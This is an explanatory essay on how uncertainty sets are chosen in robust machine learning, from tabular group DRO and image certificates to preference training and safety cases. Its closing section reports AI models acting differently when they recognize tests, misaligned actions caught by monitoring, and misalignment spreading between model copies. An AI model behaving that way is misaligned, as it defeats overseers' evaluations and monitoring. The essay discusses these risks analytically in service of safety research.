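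*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2020) describes a further difficulty with large neural networks. A network with enough parameters can fit every training case almost perfectly. Its training loss might be 0.001 for both a large group and a small one, while its loss on new cases is 0.05 for the large group and 0.40 for the small one. Group DRO does not correct this gap because it uses training loss to identify the worst group.

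The paper's remedy is stronger regularization, which limits how closely the network fits its training data, for example by stopping training early. A related adjustment adds C/√n to the loss of a group with n cases. With C = 5, a group of 100 cases gets an extra 0.5 and a group of 900 gets an extra 0.17, so training gives the small group more weight even when the network fits both perfectly.

Reweighting can make no difference when the loss only counts mistakes, because distributionally robust optimization (DRO) and ordinary training then prefer the same model. For a model with error rate p, the worst case over a chi-squared set of radius r is p + √(r × p(1 − p)). At r = 0.25, error rates of 10% and 20% become 25% and 40%, so the model with fewer mistakes on the nominal distribution still has the lower worst case. In practice developers train on smoother losses, and the two methods can then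 produce different models. But DRO has no direct way to improve accuracy unless its uncertainty set distinguishes between kinds of cases.

### When the set matches the test

Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, obtained much better results with group DRO. They started from TabPFN, a model pretrained on synthetic tables that predicts a new case by comparing it with labelled cases supplied as a reference. Their method has three steps:

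1. Sort the training cases with each outcome into clusters, and treat the clusters as groups.
2. Give TabPFN 70% of the training cases as its reference and measure each group's loss on the other 30%.
3. Adjust how much attention TabPFN pays to each reference case, so as to lower the highest group loss.

| Method | Mean group accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, ordinary training | 72.1 | 44.7 |
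| XGBoost | 72.9 | 46.0 |
| Chi-squared DRO | 70.0 | 47.8 |
| TabPFN, not adapted | 73.8 | 47.9 |
| GEORGE, an earlier cluster-based group DRO | 72.7 | 62.9 |
| TabPFN, adapted with group DRO | 79.3 | 72.6 |

*Percentages, averaged over five data sets.*

Both columns report accuracy by group rather than ordinary accuracy. For each two-valued attribute, such as sex, the researchers divided the test cases into four groups by attribute and true outcome. The mean column averages the four groups' accuracies with equal weight, regardless of group size, and the other column gives the lowest of the four. In one data set, about 85% of visits to an online shop end without a purchase. A model that always predicts "no purchase" would have an ordinary accuracy of about 85%, a mean group accuracy of 50% and a worst-group accuracy of zero.

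On this scale, chi-squared DRO is 2.9 points behind XGBoost on the mean and 1.8 ahead on the worst group. The lead could be chance, because the chi-squared figure typically varied by about 2.4 points between runs. (Kim and colleagues took the chi-squared results from an earlier study instead of running the method themselves.)

The gain from group DRO is far too large to be due to chance. Adapting the same parameters of TabPFN with ordinary training left the worst-group accuracy at 47.3%, so the gain came from the robust objective. Kim and colleagues also trained a neural network by group DRO with the true groups, and it reached 71.8%, compared with 44.7% for ordinary training.

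The old problem of perfect training fit also seems to have become more manageable. The new method changes only 8,320 parameters, or 0.016% of the model, but that is probably not the main reason it succeeds, since robust training of nearly all the parameters still reached 69.0%. Measuring losses on cases outside the reference set and stopping early may matter more.

These results seem to contradict the finding that the set matters little, but the two come from different kinds of test. On the five data sets, the training and test cases come from the same source, and the "shift" comes from a score that gives equal weight to groups defined partly by outcome. Group DRO with clusters inside each outcome guards against almost exactly that change. Liu and colleagues tested models in places where the relation between inputs and outcomes had changed in ways that the set was not built to include.

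Kim and colleagues also tested a real shift by moving models between Arizona, Massachusetts and Michigan. The average gain in worst-group accuracy over unadapted TabPFN shrank from 24.6 points to 4.2. From Massachusetts to Michigan, the adapted model did 5.4 points worse. The researchers suggest that its clusters may not have matched the groups used for scoring, because accuracy recovered when they supplied the true groups.

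A second version of their method also lets P(Y | X) vary, using predictions from different subsets of the training data. It gained 7.7 points on transfers between states, although it had done worse than the first version on the five data sets. We would expect this if conditional shift matters more between states than within one data set, but three transfers are too few to establish that.

### Building sets from observed shifts

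Liu and colleagues propose that designers study the shifts that actually occur and build methods around them. Namkoong contrasts this with the usual practice of picking an uncertainty set for mathematical convenience. In one experiment, the researchers trained models to predict income using data on people under 25, then tested the models on older groups. They first found the inputs that differed most between age groups, then built sets in which only those inputs could change. In another, they compared Nebraska with Louisiana and found that the relation between income and public insurance coverage differed most, so they tried sets that allowed changes in particular relations.

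Performance varied a lot with the choice of variables in both experiments. This supports the idea that the content of a set matters, and shows that a designer could easily choose badly. The researchers needed labelled cases from Louisiana to learn that the role of income had changed. A designer without such cases would have to hope that earlier moves between states changed the same relation.

*Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (2024) takes the idea further for changes over time by training a model on synthetic data sets whose distributions drift. The model learns to predict how a relation will continue to change instead of guarding against every change of a given size. This should work better for gradual trends than for abrupt changes like the jump in COVID-19 infections at the hospital in Linz.

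### How the studies chose their settings

The results also depend on how researchers chose each method's radius and other settings. Gardner and colleagues allowed 100 trials per method on each task and kept the settings with the highest accuracy on held-out source data. This is realistic because it uses no data from the target. But it tends to favour settings with little protection, since greater robustness usually lowers source accuracy. TableShift may therefore understate how well DRO could work for a designer with good outside evidence about the shift.

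Tuning on target data has the opposite effect. Suppose the new site in the screening example has 20% unusual cases, and a researcher tries many radii there and reports the best result. Any radius that reaches 20% selects partial review, with an expected loss of 0.042, while ordinary training would have selected automation, with an expected loss of 0.048. The researcher would credit DRO with the lower loss. But the operator did not know before deployment which radius to use. With labelled cases from the new site, the operator could have compared the options directly and chosen partial review without an uncertainty set. A fair test therefore gives the ordinary method the same target data.

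When many configurations are compared, the best score is also partly luck. With 250 labelled target cases and a true accuracy of 80%, measured accuracy is typically off by about 2.5 points. If 200 equally good models had independent errors, the best of them would score about 7 points above its true accuracy. Models tested on the same cases tend to make the same mistakes, so the gap is usually smaller, but the final score still has to come from fresh cases.

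Developers still have reason to collect target data, since Liu and colleagues found that a small validation set from the target "goes a long way". But Duan and colleagues note that such data are often unavailable while the model is being built. As a substitute, *Evaluating robustness of tabular models under meta-features based shifts* (2025) proposes splitting the existing data into training and test sets that differ as much as possible in chosen summary features. A developer could use these splits to compare radii. The splits can imitate a hospital with older patients, but they are unlikely to reproduce a change in something that nobody recorded.

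Kim and colleagues used no target data for tuning, and they found that a radius can be the least important setting. In the second version of their method, raising the radius for changes in the inputs from 0 to 1 changed validation accuracy on one data set by less than 0.1 points. In the first version, which has no radius, raising the number of clusters per outcome from two to eight lowered the average worst-group accuracy on the five data sets from 72.6% to 61.4%. The number of clusters determines which mixtures the uncertainty set contains, so a designer who tunes only a radius may be tuning the wrong setting.

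### How far the results carry over

Gardner and colleagues limit their conclusions to shifts similar to those in TableShift. The frequency of conditional shift is especially unlikely to carry over to images and text. People usually label a photograph using only what it shows, so a picture of a dog gets the same label in another country. But a row of census data leaves out much of what determines a person's income. The tabular results are therefore a better guide to systems that predict loan defaults or hospital readmissions than to systems that recognize objects.

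The advantage of tree models is also specific to tables. Large neural networks dominate work on images and language, so developers of those systems can't avoid the problems of neural networks by switching to trees. Mislabelled cases and fitting the training data perfectly can undermine worst-case training on any kind of data, but how much they do so has to be tested for each system. The method for splitting a loss into its causes applies more widely than the percentages it produced. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* also uses it to help explain why some methods for adapting models to new data failed on satellite images.

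Operators may also use an uncertainty set for reasons other than accuracy, such as to show a regulator a bound on expected loss. Comparing accuracies does not test whether that bound would have held. To test it, researchers would have to fix the set before looking at the new population, calculate the bound, and count how often the loss in later deployments exceeded it.

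## Uncertainty sets in guarantees for AI systems

AI researchers already publish some guarantees with an explicit uncertainty set, and have proposed others for more capable systems. They may choose the size of the set by following a research convention, using variation within existing data, searching over training settings, or judging which theories of the world are plausible.

### Certificates for small pixel changes

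A change too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier give a different answer. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. A robustness certificate proves that no change within a certain distance of a particular image will alter the classifier's answer. The uncertainty set is the ball of images within that distance, with no probabilities assigned to them. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) adds that a defence may decline to certify an image.

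The usual measure of distance is the largest change in any pixel value. Image files store each colour's brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a radius of 8/255 lets each value rise or fall by up to 8.

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) attributes an early argument for this measure to Ian Goodfellow and co-authors. The argument is that a change smaller than 1/255 of the range is below the precision of the pixels, so it should not alter what the picture shows. Later papers used larger radii and required only that people not notice the change. *SORA* (2026), which trains classifiers to resist attacks, uses 8/255 for most images because earlier work did, but 3/255 for grayscale images of tissue, to keep changes imperceptible and avoid altering the correct label. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, 16/255 became the norm, although *Adversarial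 Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) shows that changes of this size can erase a kerb from a picture of a bobsled.

These arguments concern what people can see, so they provide no evidence about what an attacker or a faulty camera will do. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) criticizes the field for lacking concrete security scenarios that require such small changes. An attacker who can submit any image has no reason to stay within 8 steps of an existing one. The paper also suggests that the convention lasted because precise rules make follow-up research easier.

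Proving a certificate can take a lot of computation. In randomized smoothing, a common method, the classifier labels many copies of an image with random noise added, and the most frequent label becomes the answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and at least a share p of all possible noisy copies would get that label, the answer cannot change within a distance of

*σΦ⁻¹(p),*

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution, as before. Distance here is the square root of the sum of squared changes. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard test collection, have 3,072 colour values. If each changes by 8/255, the distance is 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74. With σ = 0.5, p has to be at least 99.975%. Establishing that with 99.9% confidence takes about 27,000 runs of the classifier, even if every run gives the same label.

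*Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) cites two smoothing methods that certified correct answers for 24% and 25% of CIFAR-10 images at about this distance. Their accuracy on unaltered images was 53% and 52%. At the equivalent of 16/255, smoothing methods certified only 10%, the same rate as guessing among ten classes.

Changing the distance measure makes the task harder than necessary. A ball of radius 1.74 contains every image within 8 steps per value, but also images in which one pixel has turned from black to white. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) has the same mismatch in its certificates for a system that detects attacks on computer networks. Raising the certified radius from 0.05 to the 0.187 needed to cover the threat lowered the share of answers that were both correct and certified from 76.2% to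 69.4% for one model and from 67.5% to 55.0% for another.

Many ordinary changes lie outside these sets. Moving a picture sideways by one pixel can change the values along a sharp edge by far more than 8 steps. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that the usual certificates are unlikely to cover rotations and sideways movements.

They also stress that a certificate does not show that the answer is correct. A classifier that labels every image a cat could get a certificate for every image. An image that someone has already altered can get one too, in which case the certificate protects the wrong answer. Researchers can exclude wrong answers from their counts because they know the true labels, but an operator usually doesn't know them. Cullen and colleagues add that attackers can use certificates to work out where not to search, and recommend showing them only to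 trusted users.

### Prediction sets that allow for shift

A model can express doubt by giving several possible answers. Its prediction set might be "cat or dog" for a photograph, or "6 to 10 hours" for a day's review work. (Prediction sets contain answers, while uncertainty sets contain conditions.)

Conformal prediction is a standard way to choose the width of a prediction set. The developer scores each case in a validation sample by how badly the model predicted it, then finds a limit that 95% of the scores stay within. For each new case, the prediction set includes every answer whose score is within that limit. If new cases come from the same source as the validation cases, these sets contain the correct answer at least 95% of the time, apart from a small correction for sample size.

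Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, extend this guarantee to shifted data. Their uncertainty set contains every distribution of cases within a chosen divergence of the original one. They prove that the limit needed in the worst case is simply a higher percentile of the original scores. With a chi-squared radius r and a limit at percentile β (written as a fraction), the share of prediction sets containing the correct answer is at least

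*β − √(rβ(1 − β)).*

To guarantee 95%, the developer chooses the β that makes this expression equal to 0.95. Suppose a model predicts a day's review work with errors that follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 hour:

| Radius r | Percentile needed | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | ±1.96 hours |
| 0.01 | 96.8% | ±2.14 hours |
| 0.25 | 99.3% | ±2.68 hours |
| 1 | 99.8% | ±3.05 hours |

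The widths grow slowly because normal errors are rarely extreme. If a few errors were very large, the prediction sets would widen much faster. The higher percentiles also depend on very little data. With 400 validation cases, the limit for a radius of 1 depends on the one or two largest scores.

Cauchois and colleagues estimate the radius from the validation cases, on the view that future data could shift as much as parts of the existing data already differ. One version of the method has four steps:

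1. Pick many random directions in the input data, such as combinations of higher age and lower values on a blood test.
2. In each direction, find the group of cases for which the prediction sets fail most often. The group must contain at least a chosen share of all cases, which was one third in one experiment.
3. Raise the limit on scores until the prediction sets succeed 95% of the time in these hardest groups, for a chosen share of the directions.
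4. Calculate the radius that corresponds to this limit.

A faster version uses regression to find a direction in which scores tend to rise. The researchers call their method of estimating the shift well motivated but heuristic. It resembles choosing a radius by leaving out one past site at a time, since both estimate how much protection known difficult cases would have required. The groups differ only in their inputs, so they provide no evidence about how much the relation between inputs and answers will change at a new site. The resulting uncertainty set still covers such a change if the change's divergence is small enough.

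The researchers tested the method on newer photographs that others had collected by closely following the original procedures for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Ordinary conformal prediction sets contained the correct label for 88% of the new CIFAR-10 images, against a target of 95%, and for 80% of the new ImageNet images, against a target of 90%. The robust versions contained the correct label more often on both datasets and were not substantially larger.

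This guarantee weakens gradually outside the set. If the developer allows for a radius of 0.01 but the true divergence is 0.25, the formula still ensures a success rate of about 88%. It ensures nothing if the new site produces scores that were impossible at the old one, because the divergence is then infinite. The 95% is an average over all cases, so the success rate for a small group of patients could be much lower.

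### Robust preference training of language models

Developers adjust language models using comparisons, in which a person or another model picks the better of two answers to a prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns to predict these choices, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model rates highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Robust versions of both methods minimize the worst-case loss over a set of comparison distributions.

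In *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025) use a total variation set to reweight the comparisons in each training batch. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model at several radii and measured how often it favoured the better answer on unfamiliar data.

| Radius | Reward model on RewardBench | DPO on MT Bench | DPO on HHH Alignment |
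|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 72.3 | 61.1 | 69.2 |
| 0.2 | **72.9** | 62.5 | 69.0 |
| 0.4 | 61.0 | **64.4** | 68.5 |
| 0.8 | 54.1 | 63.5 | **70.6** |
| 1.0 | 46.4 | 62.5 | 64.5 |

*Accuracy in percent at selected radii; bold marks the highest in each column.*

The best radius was different in each column, and the researchers identified it from the test scores, which a developer would not have before deployment. The reward model's average gain of 0.6 points is about as large as the standard errors of the two figures. It includes a rise from 66.8% to 71.4% on reasoning and a fall from 45.0% to 42.5% on difficult chat questions. At a radius of 1, training can put all the weight on the comparison with the highest loss in each batch, and the reward model did no better than guessing.

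DPO at that radius also raised accuracy on data like the training data, from 60.9% to 64.5%. Robustness normally reduces accuracy on such data, so part of the benefit may come from how reweighting affects training rather than from protection against shift.

Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) tried Wasserstein and Kullback-Leibler uncertainty sets in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*. In one experiment, they trained models on preferences that mostly favoured text expressing fear, then gradually shifted the test preferences towards anger. Ordinary DPO got much worse, while both robust versions remained stable.

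They also trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with a Kullback-Leibler set. In this version, the developer sets a temperature that determines how strongly high-loss comparisons count. At one setting, scores rose from 62% to 75% on following instructions and from 3% to 22% on hard mathematics problems, but fell from 44% to 36% on multi-step reasoning stories.

A weak baseline may explain some of these gains. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, later trained the same starting model with ordinary DPO on different data. The resulting model scored 75.4% on instruction following and 19.5% on mathematics, close to what Xu and colleagues had achieved with robust training.

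Jian and Yang use a separate radius for each of three changes: the mix of groups, the prompts within each group, and which answer people prefer. The preference radius is easy to interpret because it is the largest share of choices that may reverse. Ordinary DPO keeps increasing the gap between its scores for the preferred and rejected answers. With a preference radius ρ below one half, the best gap is ln((1 − ρ)/ρ), which is 4.6 if 1% of choices may reverse and 1.4 if 20% may.

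They tried combinations of radii and kept the one with the highest average accuracy on validation data with the same mix as the training data. When all three kinds of shift occurred together, a model with half a billion parameters averaged 85.3% accuracy, compared with 82.6% for ordinary DPO, and its accuracy for the worst group was 79.9%, compared with 76.4%. Gains were smaller for a model with 1 billion parameters, at about 0.9 points when the mix of groups shifted and 1.3 when the prompts did. For that model, the Wasserstein method of Xu and colleagues had lower average accuracy than ordinary DPO in all five tests, though some of the differences were tiny.

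The shift in group proportions between training and test was outside every uncertainty set Jian and Yang tried. The six groups made up 40%, 25%, 15%, 10%, 7% and 3% of the training data and were equally common in the test data. The total variation distance between these mixes is about 0.32, which is above the largest group radius they tried, 0.2. The better accuracy is still useful evidence about the method, but the method's guarantee did not cover this test.

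The proofs in these papers cover training and don't establish how a model will behave with real users. They show that with enough data and computation, the methods come close to the lowest worst-case loss within a simple class of models. Xu and colleagues prove this for log-linear models, which are far simpler than a large language model. In their bounds, halving the error in the model's parameters takes 16 times as much data for robust DPO and four times as much for ordinary DPO. The shortcut that makes their Wasserstein version practical assumes a radius that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the sample size. That assumption suits sampling error but not a lasting change in what users want.

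### Guaranteed-safe designs and plausibility thresholds

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes building AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees. A world model describes how the system can affect its surroundings, a safety specification states what must or must not happen, and a verifier checks the system against both. The guarantee might be a proof or a limit on the probability of harm.

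The world model can be a single model, a set of models or a probability distribution over models. Its designer decides how much uncertainty to include. Under the proposal, the model should overestimate possible effects where feasible. A warehouse robot's model might allow any floor friction within a wide range, so that a proof that the robot stops in time applies to all those floors. The model only has to describe what matters for the specification, which for the robot includes how fast people can walk.

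*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, offers a way to decide which models to include. A safety system starts with a list of models of the world, assigns each a probability, and updates these probabilities as data arrive. Before an agent acts, the system selects every model whose probability is at least a threshold α. It then uses the highest probability of harm under any of these models as its upper limit on the true probability of harm.

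Suppose an agent at a hospital wants to run a command that deletes files:

| Theory | Current probability | Probability of serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| It deletes only temporary files | 0.900 | 0.001 |
| It may also delete a backup | 0.095 | 0.010 |
| It may delete the only copy of some records | 0.005 | 0.600 |

With a threshold of 0.01, the third theory drops out and the limit on harm is 1%. Lowering the threshold to 0.004 keeps all three theories and raises the limit to 60%, so a cautious system would block the command. The threshold therefore works like a radius, except that a lower threshold gives a larger set. The average over all three theories is only about 0.5%, so the method gives a lot of weight to a theory that is probably false.

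The proof uses a property of Bayesian updating. If one of the theories really generates the data, the chance that its probability ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ. The true theory therefore stays in the set at every step, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, if

*α < δ × (starting probability of the true theory).*

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. If the true theory started with a probability of 0.1, α has to be below 0.005. If it started at one in a million, α has to be below one in 20 million, and as many as 20 million theories could pass the threshold. Nobody knows the true theory's starting probability in advance, so the designer has to guess how low it might be.

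The main objection is that the true theory may not be on the list. For example, the command might trigger a script in another department, which none of the theories allows for. The proof then fails, and lowering the threshold doesn't help because it only admits theories that are already on the list.

A much longer starting list, such as every theory that can be written as a short computer program, is less likely to omit the correct theory. But each theory starts with a smaller probability, so α has to be lower. The larger set will often include a theory under which almost any action is dangerous, and the system may then block too many actions to be useful.

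Another reply is to include deliberately pessimistic theories. The limit on harm still holds if the set contains a false theory that predicts at least as much harm from the proposed action as the true theory does. For the command, this could be a theory that it might alter any file the agent can reach, which is easier to write down than an exact description of the hospital's computers. But if the pessimistic theory also makes wrong predictions about everyday events, its probability will fall below the threshold as data accumulates.

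A third reply is to revise the model during use. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) envisions agents that would learn world models that can be formally checked, and would detect, quantify and correct departures from what their designers intended. This would help with errors that show up before they cause serious harm, but not when the loss of the records is the first sign that the model is missing a theory.

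*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists verifiable world models as a research direction and describes them as still "challenging to construct". For now, guarantees based on such models seem more realistic for a robot in a fenced area than for an agent with internet access, because it is much easier to list what can happen inside the fence.

### Safety arguments for current frontier models

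Developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models, publish risk reports and safety frameworks that combine test results with arguments about how people will use the models. These arguments also depend on a set of deployment conditions, but that set is harder to identify than a ball around an image.

In a 2026 post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, researchers write that a failure found in an audit matters more if a similar situation could plausibly arise in real use and the model would act the same way there. It might not, because some models change their behaviour when they recognize a test. The researchers saw signs of this in some runs, and chose their main examples from runs in which the model did not mention being tested. They caution that this is far from enough to settle the matter.

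This is a difficult problem for any guarantee based on distance. Many of the methods in earlier sections assume that a small change in conditions causes only a small change in loss. But a model could behave well in a test and badly in an almost identical real task because the test contained one unrealistic file name. The loss would then jump, as the seller's revenue does in the pricing example.

Anthropic's reports treat deployment uncertainty as part of the safety case. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a claim that the model could not undermine the assessment of its own alignment, and considers evaluation awareness and realism under that claim. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview lists deployment and usage patterns among the background evidence. According to the blog post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic's August 2026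 risk report covers a non-exhaustive list of three threats: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons.

OpenAI tested a new monitoring system by replaying a small number of internal deployments in which a model had previously taken misaligned actions. The new system caught considerably more of these actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones it missed to be low severity. Replaying real incidents avoids some of the artificiality of invented tests but, like an uncertainty set built from past sites, covers only the kinds of failure that have already happened. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines the scope of its risk assessments by type of deployment. It covers externally released models and, in some cases, internal use that carries a risk of models circumventing oversight.

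Changes that start after release are especially hard to test for in advance. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* warns that misaligned behaviour could spread between copies of a model during use, and that this risk will probably grow as models keep more memory and see more of a company's work. It found no explicit discussion of this risk for a particular deployment except in Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos.

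These statements all describe the differences between testing and use in words, without giving a numerical range, though a simple one is possible. If a developer runs 1,000 independent tests and sees no failures, the failure rate under test conditions is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. If no situation is more than ten times as common in use as in the tests, the failure rate in use is below about 3%. An outside reviewer could challenge the factor of ten using records of how people use the model. But the limit would not cover situations that the tests could never produce, and it would fail if the model behaved differently because it recognized the tests.
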